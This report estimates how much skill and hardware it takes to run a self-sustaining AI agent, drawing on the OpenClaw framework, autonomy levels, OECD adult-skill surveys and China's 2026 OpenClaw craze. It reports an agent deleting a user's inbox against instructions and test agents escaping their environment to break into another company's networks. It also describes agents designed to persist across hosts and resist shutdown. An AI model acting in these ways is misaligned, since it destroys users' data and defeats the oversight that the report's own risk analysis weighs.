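# How much skill and hardware it takes to run a self-sustaining AI agent

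## What a self-sustaining AI agent is

A self-sustaining AI agent is a program built around a language model that pays its running costs from its own income and keeps going without work from its operator, the person who set it up and started it. Its costs are model fees, server rent and charges for any online services it uses. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists freelance work, trading and automated publishing as possible sources of income. The paper acknowledges that no full example exists yet and attributes this partly to the gap between what agents cost and what they earn.

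Many people already run AI agents, and a few of those agents have earned some money. The remaining obstacle to a self-sustaining agent might be programming skill, a better computer, or a profitable line of business. How many people could run one depends on which of these is missing.

### Models, agents and frameworks

A model here is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. On its own, it does nothing between requests and retains nothing from them, so it can use an earlier exchange only if that exchange is included with the new request.

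An agent is a model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. The software that connects them is called an agent framework, and it works in a loop. The framework sends the model the agent's standing instructions, some stored notes and whatever has just happened, such as an email arriving or an hour passing, all as text. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page or run a program. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until a reply contains no requests. Each pass through the loop takes money or computing time.

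OpenClaw is a widely used framework of this kind. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it was released in November 2025, was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, and is an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes actions without waiting for a prompt. A non-profit foundation develops it. OpenClaw's documentation describes a "self-hosted gateway", a single program that the user leaves running on a laptop or server to pass messages between the agent and chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The user supplies the computer and access to a model, usually through an API key, a secret code that the model's provider uses to identify and bill the customer.

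OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in the contents of a folder of text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, USER.md the preferences of the person the agent works for, and MEMORY.md facts worth keeping. A dated log records each day. The framework loads the instructions, persona and user notes at the start of every session, so a model with no memory of the previous day can continue as the same character. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an explainer by the research lab Bau Lab, compares the SOUL file to a constitution. The files are written in prose, so someone who wants a more cautious agent can add a sentence saying so.

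An instruction does not guarantee that an agent will comply, though. Krebs on Security recounts how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it quickly delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. An agent that nobody is watching has no one to intervene like this.

OpenClaw also has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes the agent on a schedule even if nobody has written to it. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLife* that they built six agents on OpenClaw and ran them on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Early on, they had the heartbeat set to five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time, and finding nothing to do.

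### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The user sends and receives text over the internet but never holds the model's weights, and the provider charges by use. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on a machine they own or rent. Masumori and colleagues ran five of their six agents on hosted models (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT) and the sixth on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model on a local machine.

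Whether an agent uses a provider's model or an open-weight one affects who can shut it down. A provider can close the account, which leaves the agent with its instructions and diary but no model to read them. No model provider can do this to an agent that runs on an open-weight model, but someone has to find a computer powerful enough to run the model, and whoever controls that computer can turn the agent off.

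### A definition and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* as a lasting AI system that obtains and manages whatever it needs to stay running, makes its own plans and decisions, and carries them out through software and online services, all without continuing human involvement. Such an agent has four properties. *Operational independence* means that it carries out its tasks without real-time supervision. *Resource autonomy* means that it can obtain and spend enough money, computing credit or paid services to stay running without a fixed human sponsor. *Persistence* means that it can move to other machines, or restart on them, so that no single party can easily shut it down. *Adaptive capability* means that it can change its methods or tools when circumstances change. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer fixes the overall goal, such as steady revenue, and that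 the agent adjusts only the means. They also assume that the model has no consciousness.

Few agents will acquire all four properties at once, so Qu and colleagues arrange them as a progression.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Uses tools over many steps under outside supervision | A human sponsor | The sponsor stops the program or withdraws its credentials |
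| 2. Self-funding | Holds and spends money; expected income covers running costs | The agent, from income | The host shuts down the machine or the account, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3. Able to replace its host | Sets itself up on a new machine and resumes | The agent, from income | Shutdowns that outpace new copies, or a change in the market that it cannot follow |
| 4. Able to adapt | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and undoes the bad ones | The agent, from income | No single administrator can; a lasting loss of income still would |

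At Level 4, the developer starts the agent and walks away, and whether it keeps running no longer depends on what the developer wants or does. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach".

Under this section's definition, a Level 1 agent is not self-sustaining, a Level 2 agent is only self-funding, and agents at Levels 3 and 4 are self-sustaining. The line between Levels 2 and 3 can be blurry, because a Level 2 agent on a reliable server might run for months without human help, doing everything a self-sustaining agent does. But when the hosting company closes the account or retires the machine, the agent shuts down for good unless its operator intervenes. A Level 3 agent can move but cannot change its methods, so it survives only while its one way of earning money keeps working.

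Accounts of Level 2 often overstate the importance of the wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptocurrency and AI, lists the belief that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception. A wallet lets software make payments without a person approving each one, but conventional payment systems also allow this, and the server's administrator can still switch the agent off.

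*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades an agent by the role left to its user, and treats the grade as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the model's ability. An agent could get the top grade while its owner pays all its bills. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) examines whether anybody can override an agent, and treats this as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly the underlying systems resist interference. It cites Spore.fun, a platform that runs agents inside sealed hardware where, according to the paper, even the person who deployed an agent cannot stop it alone. An agent that nobody can switch off may still run out of money within a week. A self-sustaining agent also does not have to resist shutdown, so one that earns enough to cover its costs, finds a new server when the old one fails, and halts as soon as its owner tells it to still qualifies.

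A self-sustaining agent can have an owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on agents that outlive their owners, describes the usual arrangement on blockchain systems, in which the agent pays for its own upkeep from its earnings, while the owner holds the keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect agents that pay their developers to appear before agents that keep all their earnings, because developers have a reason to build the first kind.

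### Four test cases

An agent that runs on its owner's subscription is a Level 1 agent, because it stops when the owner stops paying. It may need no attention for months while it runs on a home computer, sorting mail and posting to a website, but it is still Level 1. It would be self-funding if its earnings went into an account from which the subscription was paid automatically, and if they also covered everything else it uses. The account could still be in the owner's name.

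An agent that covers its costs but needs an hour of repairs from its owner every week is self-funding, but not self-sustaining. The distinction is easy to miss because the owner's time doesn't appear on any invoice. If the agent clears $20 a week after costs, the owner is in effect earning $20 an hour for the repairs. Many agents described as running themselves may depend on this kind of labour. The OpenLife agents did. Masumori and colleagues report that they opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and built changes the agents requested, but didn't direct the agents' daily behaviour.

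An agent living off a large initial gift is harder to classify. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art, ran a social media account and, according to Hu and Rong, asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Hu and Rong call this an investment, but it arrives only once, so for paying bills it works like a gift. At $15 a day, a figure from OpenLife, $50,000 would keep an agent running for about nine years, and it would look self-sustaining from outside the whole time.

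Qu and colleagues compare income with costs over "a relevant horizon", so the result depends on the period chosen. The agent's income easily covers its costs in the week the money arrived, but not over the following year unless more comes in. The longer period is the sensible one, and by that measure an agent that only spends down a gift is not self-funding, however slowly it spends. A very large, well-invested gift is an exception, because interest counts as income. At a return of 5 percent a year, roughly $110,000 would yield $15 a day indefinitely.

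The OpenLife agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none of them earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May 2026, Masumori and colleagues kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On the 85th day, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled from its own writing and put on sale. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

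The remaining kind of agent earns enough to cover its costs and moves itself to a new machine when it loses the old one. It fully meets the definition, but there is less evidence for it than for the other kinds. Spore.fun is the closest example. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents there that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay for their upkeep and produce successor agents, only some of which survive. Qu and colleagues place Spore.fun among systems that fall short, because most of these systems depend on a single source of money, usually the sale of meme coins, which one change in platform policy can remove.

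### Agents that people launch and models that escape

Public discussion tends to confuse an agent that a person sets running on purpose with a model that breaks out of the company that made it. Hyperdimensional's 2026 essay *on the loose* helps to separate the two by distinguishing "rogue" from "sovereign". The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident were rogue because, while under test at OpenAI, they exploited weaknesses in their testing environment, reached the internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's approval. They were not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers the whole time and they made no attempt to copy themselves or find other machines, so somebody could in the end have shut them down. Nor were they self-sustaining, since OpenAI was paying for everything.

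For an agent to escape, the model must be capable and the company's security must have a hole. A person who wants to launch an agent doesn't need to steal a model, because he or she can pay for a hosted one or download an open-weight one. The essay's author reports having met people, some of them well-resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation cannot be unsafe. The question of how much skill an operator needs is about launches, so the rest of this report covers launched agents.

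The skill and hardware needed to run a self-sustaining agent determine what kind of oversight could work against catastrophic risk. If only a few groups can keep such an agent running, watching those groups may be enough. If anyone with a laptop can, that will not be enough, and protection has to come from the services the agents use. Even a few systems that are hard to shut down can do disproportionate damage, as Qu and colleagues point out, citing early malware and botnets as precedents.

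### Starting, housing, earning and keeping alive

"Can an ordinary person run one?" is really four questions, because running a self-sustaining agent takes four kinds of work.

Starting an agent means installing a framework, connecting it to a model and getting a response. Hosting it means providing a computer that stays on and online. If the model runs on that computer too, the computer also has to be powerful enough to run it. Earning means finding something that strangers will pay more for than it costs the agent to deliver. Keeping the agent running means dealing with whatever goes wrong afterwards, such as a login that expires, an update that breaks a tool or a platform that bans the account.

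The claim that anyone can run an agent is most believable when it comes to starting one. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a new user needs a supported version of one other piece of software, an API key and five minutes. This is the project's own estimate, and it may be optimistic for people outside the page's stated audience of developers, power users and teams. Even so, James Wilson, a technology editor whom Krebs on Security interviewed, thinks many people are starting OpenClaw on their laptops and letting it run without the precautions he would insist on.

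An agent running on a laptop stops when the owner shuts the lid and the laptop goes to sleep, and a person who set the agent up in five minutes may not know why it stopped. The obstacles aren't always ones a programmer would expect. Masumori and colleagues found that sign-up barriers, phone verification and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) stood in their agents' way. Almost any adult with a phone can get past these in a minute, so to that extent keeping an agent running requires a person more than it requires an engineer. This helps operators without technical skills, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave the agent unattended.

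Earning money may be the task that technical skill helps with least. Masumori and colleagues, who built OpenLife, could rebuild an agent framework's memory and write new components while the system was running, yet their agents took in $5 in twelve weeks. They blame both machinery that was not yet good enough for sustained, self-directed work and a world that offers agents almost no way to earn. They observed that a model that can solve a problem it is given is much weaker at finding, unprompted, the problems worth solving for its own survival. Their agents had no assigned business, and an operator who picked one for the agent and cared only about profit might well do better. But that operator would be contributing commercial judgement, which is a different talent from software engineering and may belong to different people.

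## What ordinary computer skill is

Whether starting, housing or repairing an agent takes ordinary or unusual skill depends on how many adults could do it. People in the software industry are poorly placed to estimate this number, because most of their colleagues could do the work. Here, ordinary skill means what an adult in the middle of the population can do, and unusual skill means what fewer than one adult in twenty can do, with a wide range of skill in between.

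### Testing problem solving on a computer

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. Its first cycle, in the 2010s, included a test of "problem solving in technology-rich environments", with 14 tasks that used email, web pages and spreadsheets. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the tasks and places them on a 500-point scale of difficulty. A person's score is the difficulty at which they complete tasks successfully 67 percent of the time.

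The table gives examples from each level, with the share of Australian adults who reached it, according to Information Access Group's *Computer skills*.

| Level | Score | Example tasks | Australian adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 241 | None of the 14 was this easy; a typical problem would use one function of a familiar program | 13% |
| 1 | 241–290 | Email information to three people; sort replies to a party invitation into existing folders | 31% |
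| 2 | 291–340 | Return a lamp through a shop's website, using an email and an unfamiliar form; find the most trustworthy website about a sprained ankle | 25% |
| 3 | 341 and over | Schedule meeting rooms from several emails and resolve a conflict; move attendance records from an email into a spreadsheet and calculate with them | 3.2% |

These shares add up to about 72 percent because the remaining adults have no score. According to the OECD, people across the survey without a score had never used a computer, had failed a short check of basic computer skills, had declined to take the test on a computer, or could not read well enough to attempt the check. The OECD found that those who declined resembled people without computer skills more than people who took the test, although some may have been skilled users who preferred paper. Most adults without a score therefore probably belong near the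 bottom of the scale.

Australia's result was not unusually bad. The OECD's *Adults, Computers and Problem Solving* puts around 40 percent of adults at the higher levels in the best-performing countries, the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, and around 20 percent in Ireland, Poland and the Slovak Republic. Even in the strongest countries, most adults scored below the level of a task like returning a lamp online.

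The levels also make people look more reliable than they are. Someone with a score of 340, at the very top of Level 2, gets a Level 2 task right 76 percent of the time. Setting up unfamiliar software usually involves several tasks in a row. If it involved five independent Level 2 tasks, this fairly skilled person would complete all five on the first attempt only about a quarter of the time. This estimate doesn't account for people trying again, as they can in practice, but it helps explain how a capable reader can fail to complete a guide made up of simple steps.

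None of the 14 tasks involves installing a program, typing a command or reading a server's error message. *Problem Solving in Technology-Rich Environments*, a guide to the test from Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning, says the test measures the thinking people need to find, judge and use information, not "computer literacy". A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone can run a server. It is better evidence that they can work out how to get past an unexpected problem, which is a good deal of repair work.

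### The 2023 test

For its 2023 survey, the OECD replaced the computer test with a test of "adaptive problem solving". The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* defines this as the capacity to reach a goal in a changing situation where no solution method is immediately available. The problems involve physical and social resources as well as digital ones, and people have to keep checking their progress. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average share of adults at each level across participating OECD countries.

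| Level | Score | What adults at this level can do | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | Solve very simple problems, usually in one step, with nothing hidden | 7.7% |
| 1 | 176–225 | Solve simple problems with one stated goal and a few steps | 21.5% |
| 2 | 226–275 | Take several steps towards one target; cope with changes that are obvious and come one at a time | 38.5% |
| 3 | 276–325 | Pursue several goals at once; cope with frequent changes and predict the next ones | 27.3% |
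| 4 | 326 and over | Make sense of a badly defined problem; adapt to hidden or unexpected changes, even if that means rethinking the whole problem | 5.0% |

The average score is 251, in the middle of Level 2, so the description of Level 2 is the best available description of the ordinary adult. Adults at this level can carry out a plan with several steps. If the situation changes, they can pick out the relevant information when someone points out the change or it is obvious. An agent that stops and displays a notice that its password has expired is a problem of this kind. An agent that keeps running but stops delivering its work to customers, without any notice, is a harder problem, probably at Level 3 or 4. About 32 percent of adults reach Level 3 or above.

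These averages hide large differences between countries. In Finland 13 percent of adults reach Level 4, while the figure is below 1 percent in Chile, Italy, Korea, Lithuania, Poland and the Slovak Republic. The test measures how people handle problems they have not met before, whereas a trained technician has met most server problems many times, so Korea's low figure does not mean that hardly any Koreans can run a server. Training can make up for a middling score, and people with high scores still need it.

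Skill also varies with age, and the gap differs by country. The OECD reports that younger adults outscored those aged 55 to 65 by more than 50 points in Estonia but by only 14 in Sweden.

The two tests cannot show whether people have become better at this since the 2010s. The earlier computer test left out many adults who were unfamiliar with digital devices, while the 2023 test was designed to include them. The levels are also numbered differently, so a score of 280 was Level 1 on the old scale and is Level 3 on the new one. Trends in literacy and numeracy can be followed, because 27 of the 31 countries and economies in the 2023 survey had taken part before, according to the OECD's *Executive summary*.

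According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024), the share of adults who use the internet rose from 76 percent in 2012 to 93 percent in 2023 on average across OECD countries. So the group with no computer experience is now much smaller, regardless of how problem-solving skills have changed.

### What people have done recently

Official statistics on digital skills instead measure what people have done, because people are poor judges of their own ability. Statisticians ask what people have done in the past three months and treat having done it as a sign of skill. The standard is low. *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts a person as having basic digital skills if they have done at least one activity in each of five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety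 and problem solving. Only eight countries have supplied overall figures on this measure, and the share of internet users who meet the standard ranges from 16 to 74 percent.

More countries report on individual skill areas. Using data from 2021 to 2024, ITU finds that on average 70 percent of internet users have at least basic skills in problem solving and 57 percent in safety.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks about installing software and changing settings, but its questions are too broad to identify the skill an agent's operator needs. As listed in AllThatStats' *Individuals' level of computer skills (2021 onwards)*, they cover downloading or installing "software or apps" and changing the settings of any "software, app or device". Anyone who has added a game to a phone and turned off its notifications can answer yes to both. An older item in the United Nations list of computer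 activities, "finding, downloading, installing and configuring software", comes closer, because configuring a program means choosing how it should work.

People differ more sharply in whether they write code. Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026) reports that 14.9 percent of internet users aged 16 to 19 wrote code in the three months before the 2025 survey (19.8 percent of boys and 10.0 percent of girls). The girls led the general population aged 16 to 74 by at least 0.4 percentage points in every activity Eurostat compared, so at most 9.6 percent of internet users in that wider group wrote code. The true figure is probably well below this, since even among people aged 16 to 29, only 19 percent of men and 9 percent of women did so, according to Eurostat data in Lisbon Council's *Individuals who wrote code in a programming language by sex (2025)*.

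The share is likely even lower outside Europe. ITU's *Skills development remains crucial to connect the unconnected* (2021) found that more than 10 percent of people had recently written a program in only 15 percent of countries with data. This figure predates chatbots that can write programs on request.

Recent activity is an imperfect measure of ability. It counts a pupil who typed in one classroom exercise as a coder, but not a retired engineer who has not programmed since spring. A person who asks a chatbot for a short program and then runs it might also reasonably answer the question either way.

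### How many people develop software

Many people who have written code could not keep a program working for other people, so employment figures give a narrower count. ICT Business' *2026 EU Report Shows Digital Progress, Urges Closing Structural Gaps* puts specialists in information and communication technology at 5 percent of EU employment in 2025. Roughly 200 million people work in the EU, so that is about 10 million specialists, or about 3 percent of people aged 16 to 74.

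Not all of them are developers, because the category also includes fields such as cybersecurity and data management. Assuming half of them develop software, the EU has about 5 million professional developers, or 1.5 percent of people aged 16 to 74. ITU counted 5.5 billion people online worldwide in 2024, and applying the same rate to them gives about 80 million developers. The real number must be lower, because the EU is richer than most of the world and the online population includes children. Including hobbyists and volunteers would raise the total, but few of them maintain software as regularly as paid developers do.

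### A skill ladder

The five-rung ladder below was made for this report and is not an established scale. It has a precedent in the older United Nations list. The World Bank notes that the activities on that list run broadly from less to more complex, with writing a program at the end. The share for each rung is the share of people in the EU who are on that rung or a higher one.

| Rung | What the person can do | Rough share | Basis |
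|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses apps and opens accounts | 75–95% | Measured |
| 2 | Follows written instructions, including pasting commands | 30–60% | Inferred from measured skills |
| 3 | Runs a server and diagnoses faults | 3–10% | Inferred, with little to go on |
| 4 | Writes and maintains software | 2–5% | Inferred, below a ceiling of 9.6% who write any code |
| 5 | Designs systems that run unattended on several hosts | About 0.3% | Little better than a guess |

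The evidence is firmest for rung 1. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) reports that 94 percent of people in the EU had used the internet in the previous three months and that 74 percent had bought something online. Buying online usually involves entering an address and payment details, and often opening an account.

The range for rung 2 is wide because it depends heavily on the instructions. About 71 percent of adults reach Level 2 or above on the OECD's 2023 test, and the upper end assumes that most, but not all, of them could copy a command from a page and paste it as instructed. The lower end is the third of adults who reach Level 3 or above. They have a fair chance of carrying on when the guide is slightly out of date and the screen no longer matches the picture.

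None of these surveys covers servers, so the share of people on rung 3 has to be estimated from the rungs next to it. The 3 percent of people who work as technology specialists are a reasonable lower end, although some of them never touch a server. The upper end is close to the upper limit for the share of people who write code. It could be too low if many hobbyists run servers but never program. But by the same comparison with teenage girls in Eurostat's figures, only about 24 percent of EU internet users use advanced spreadsheet features, and running a server is surely much rarer.

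The lower figure for rung 4 includes professional developers and a few serious amateurs, and the upper one assumes that about half of the people who write any code could also maintain it. The estimate for rung 5 assumes that one technology specialist in ten designs systems that keep working across several machines with nobody watching. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

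By the definitions at the start of this section, rung 1 takes ordinary skill. Rung 2 does too if the instructions are good, and takes somewhat more if they are not. Rung 4 takes unusual skill, and rung 5 very unusual skill. Rung 3 lies between ordinary and unusual, which matters because diagnosing faults is the part of the work that somebody has to keep doing after an agent has started.

People do not always learn the skills on the ladder in order. Some programmers have never set up a server, and some people who run one at home cannot program, so the ladder is better for ranking tasks than for ranking people.

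### Four senses of "within reach"

Whether a beginner could set up a home server can depend on whether they have a good guide. Suppose a family wants to keep its photographs on a computer at home instead of paying a company to store them. The computer has to stay on, accept photographs from everyone's phones, keep strangers out and hold a second copy in case the disk fails.

Doing this without help takes rung 3 skill. The person has to know that all four requirements exist, choose software that meets them, and notice when one is no longer met. Perhaps 3 to 10 percent of adults could do it.

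With written instructions, the same job drops to rung 2, and roughly 30 to 60 percent of adults could get the server running. OpenClaw's quick installation lowers the skill needed in the same way. Instructions help much less with upkeep, because a guide covers only what its writer expected. When the disk fills up eight months later, or an update locks the phones out, the family may not know what to search for, and the work is back at rung 3.

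Almost anyone on rung 1 who has the money can get the job done by paying for help. The family can buy a ready-made device or hire a technician, but they have to pay again for every fault. An hour's repair at $60 would use up four days of the $15 daily allowance that the OpenLife agents ran on. A self-funding agent would have to earn that money too, and somebody would still have to notice the fault and call the technician.

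A person can paste an error message into a chatbot and follow the reply. This may suit the ordinary adult particularly well, because people at Level 2 on the 2023 test can deal with a change once someone points it out, and a chatbot can do that. If its advice is good enough, many people on rung 2 could do work that used to require rung 3, but we need evidence about the AI to know how often it is good enough. The person still has to notice that the photographs have stopped arriving, describe the problem accurately, and hesitate before running a command that would erase the disk.

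People would also have to use the tools. One in three people in the EU used generative AI in 2025. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that use varied by age, from 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 to 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74, and by country, from 18 percent in Romania to 56 percent in Norway, which is outside the EU. These figures don't measure how many people could use it. A gap in use can close much faster than a gap in skill, because opening a chatbot takes a minute and learning to run a server takes months.

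## Whether ordinary people can start an agent

Most adults who use the internet could probably get an AI agent running now, although in early 2026 many needed someone else to install it. The best evidence comes from China, where large numbers of people with no technical background tried to start OpenClaw agents in March 2026. Many succeeded, though a lot of them gave up within weeks.

### The work of starting one

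In early 2026, an OpenClaw user had to arrange six things. The table rates each one on the skill ladder, where rung 1 means using apps, rung 2 means following written instructions, and rung 3 means running a server. The ratings are judgements, not survey results.

| Task | What the user does | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Leaves a computer on, or rents a server from a cloud company | 1 for a computer at home, 2 or 3 for a rented server |
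| Framework | Installs OpenClaw and the software it depends on | 2 |
| Model account | Registers with a provider, adds a means of payment and copies the API key | 1 or 2 |
| Messaging channel | Links the agent to a chat app | 2 |
| Permissions | Decides which files, accounts and tools the agent can use, and who can give it orders | 1 to accept the defaults, 3 to choose well |
| Instructions | Writes down in ordinary prose what the agent should do | 1 |

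None of this requires writing software, and somebody on rung 2 can do most of it with a good guide. Part of the difficulty is the number of decisions. Early versions of OpenClaw let users choose the model, the gateway settings, the plug-ins, the chat channels and the skills (add-ons that teach an agent a new task). A developer may enjoy that freedom, but a newcomer has to learn what each option means.

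Some people without a technical job set up an agent on their own. KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* describes Wang, a 35-year-old content director at a large Chinese technology company, who got OpenClaw running on his desktop after getting past hurdles including registration, payment and the gateway. Nearly all Chinese users met the same hurdles, according to KrASIA. Some of these hurdles were probably specific to China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models on the mainland, so it is harder to open a paid account with either company there.

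Overly generous permissions, unlike mistakes in the other five tasks, don't stop the agent from working. If the API key is wrong or the chat app isn't linked, the agent doesn't answer, and the user knows that something is missing. But a beginner who has granted too many permissions can finish the installation, see the agent reply and reasonably conclude that everything is in order.

### The queues of March 2026

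On Friday 6 March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, the company behind the WeChat app, to have OpenClaw installed on their computers. Engineers from Tencent's cloud division did this for students, retirees and office workers, as Gordon reports in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026). The title is Chinese slang for running an OpenClaw agent and refers to the program's red logo. Thorbecke, in *China’s AI lobster craze comes with claws*, gives a lower count of "hundreds", and Tencent claimed to have helped hundreds of users.

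The crowd included a retired aviation engineer, a nine-year-old schoolchild and people who had flown in from Hangzhou the night before, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026). Thorbecke adds that the engineer wanted to "keep up with the times", while a fourth-grader hoped for help with homework and games. Five days later about 1,000 people came to a similar session at Baidu in Beijing, according to CNA's *China’s ‘lobster’ craze*. At a class run by the AI company Zhipu, Reuters met Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who wanted an agent to organise what he knew about his trade (*OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, 2026).

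This was close to a natural experiment, since thousands of people with very different backgrounds attempted the same task in the same few weeks. Hundreds of people went home from Shenzhen with OpenClaw installed, whatever they knew about computers, which suggests that agents are easy to start. But they had travelled across the city and queued to have it installed for them, which suggests that many doubted they could manage the advertised five-minute setup at home.

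The length of the queue overstates how many people were unable to install the program themselves. Alex Li, who runs a one-person ski brand, said he waited about three hours for an installation that took only a few minutes. He said the one-on-one questions afterwards took much longer, because people were eager to talk to Tencent's engineers. Some people were therefore queuing for advice, and others presumably for the event itself (Baidu's session had a claw machine with toy lobsters).

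The crowds were also unrepresentative of the population. In the queue, Li met Tencent employees, a retired finance teacher and people who make short videos for a living. Baidu had planned its session for its own staff, and CNA found that nearby office workers and employees' relatives also came. Many of the attendees lived or worked near the technology industry, and all were curious enough to spend an afternoon there.

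Paid installation is better evidence that people struggled, because OpenClaw is free. CNA found listings for remote or in-home help at 20 to 299 yuan, or about $3 to $43. China Innovation Watch reports 100 to 500 yuan for a remote installation, and Gordon reports 500 yuan ($72) for a visit in person. Some customers could probably have followed a guide but preferred not to. A seller who charges 20 yuan cannot be spending long on each customer, and prices that low would not last if only a few people knew how to do the job.

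The public events also handled a small share of installations. By 9 March, according to China Innovation Watch, Tencent Cloud had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on Lighthouse, its range of small rented servers. That is roughly a hundred times the number who queued in Shenzhen. The rest started some other way, perhaps by following a tutorial, paying an installer or using Tencent Cloud's own shortcut. Many of them must have been developers, and nobody recorded how many people tried at home and failed.

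In March 2026, an ordinary person could usually get an agent running, but often with a few minutes of help from someone more skilled. At five minutes each, 1,000 installations would take about 83 hours, or one long day for ten engineers.

### What happened to the users

Nobody seems to have published the most useful figure, the share of people who installed OpenClaw in March and still ran it that summer. CNA noted in March that there were no official figures even for how many people had adopted it.

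Many accounts describe people giving up. On 19 March, Reuters quoted a post titled "Goodbye OpenClaw", which complained that ordinary people spent tens or hundreds of yuan and might get only "a pile of useless data". Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that in less than a month many non-technical users had concluded that running their own agent was too slow, difficult and expensive. By early April, according to Taipei Times (2026), people who had sold installation services were selling removal services or repairing the damage by recovering customers' lost files.

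Cost seems to have mattered at least as much as difficulty. Global Voices translates a post by the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing, who put a basic cloud server at 50 to 200 yuan a month and a cheap Chinese model at 30 to 80 yuan. He considered this barely enough to keep an agent running. Serious work cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day. He complained that people had expected an employee who worked for them around the clock, but instead had to work to support it. People who quit over the cost had managed to start an agent, and they would have had less reason to quit if it had earned enough to cover its own expenses.

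Measures of public interest fell steeply. 虎嗅's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site also known as Huxiu, gives several:

| Measure | At the height of the craze | By late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | About 28.8 million | Under 10 million |
| New stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, where developers share code | About 5,900 a day | About 800 a week |
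| Weekly downloads | Over 1.5 million | Back to the level before the craze |

Weekly new stars fell by about 98 percent. But none of these measures counts people who kept using the program. Visits and stars mostly track newcomers, who stop arriving when a craze ends even if existing users stay. Downloads include updates, and OpenClaw had released a stable version about every two days before going nearly seven weeks without one, until 31 August. That gap would have reduced downloads even among people who still used the program.

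*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a Chinese technology outlet that called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", largely because of the high barrier to entry and the cost of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Capelouto also notes that the United States now has more OpenClaw installations than China. In March, the security firm SecurityScorecard had counted nearly twice as many in China as in the United States. The reversal is consistent with Chinese users leaving in large numbers, but growth in America or a move to other products could also have caused it.

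Many Chinese users moved to other products. Five large cloud companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, offered one-click installation on their servers within weeks of the craze starting, according to China Innovation Watch. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026) counts dozens of Chinese firms that released similar tools, often built on OpenClaw's own code. Tencent let people control its QClaw and WorkBuddy agents through WeChat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw and ByteDance's ArkClaw ran entirely on the companies' own computers. Global Voices reports that official security warnings pushed users towards such versions, which people saw as safer.

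At the end of August, 虎嗅 wrote that nearly every rival to OpenClaw could be installed with a download and a click. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's agent, Codex, had 20 million active users that month. Many people seem to have wanted an agent that somebody else had set up, so OpenClaw's decline doesn't mean that people lost interest in agents.

### The packaging argument

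People can run a packaged agent without the skill to set one up. Somebody must know how to install the framework, connect a model and set sensible permissions, but they only have to do it once, and every later user gets a copy. If this is right, the number of people who could set up an agent themselves is a poor guide to the number who could run one. Web browsers are similar, since billions of people use them but few could build one.

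Packages save skilled work once enough people use them. If preparing one takes 10,000 hours of skilled work and 100,000 people use it, that is six minutes per user, about as long as an engineer in Shenzhen spent on one installation. With a million users, it is 36 seconds. But the saving applies only to work that is the same for everybody. If each user also needs an hour of individual help every month, a package does not shorten that hour.

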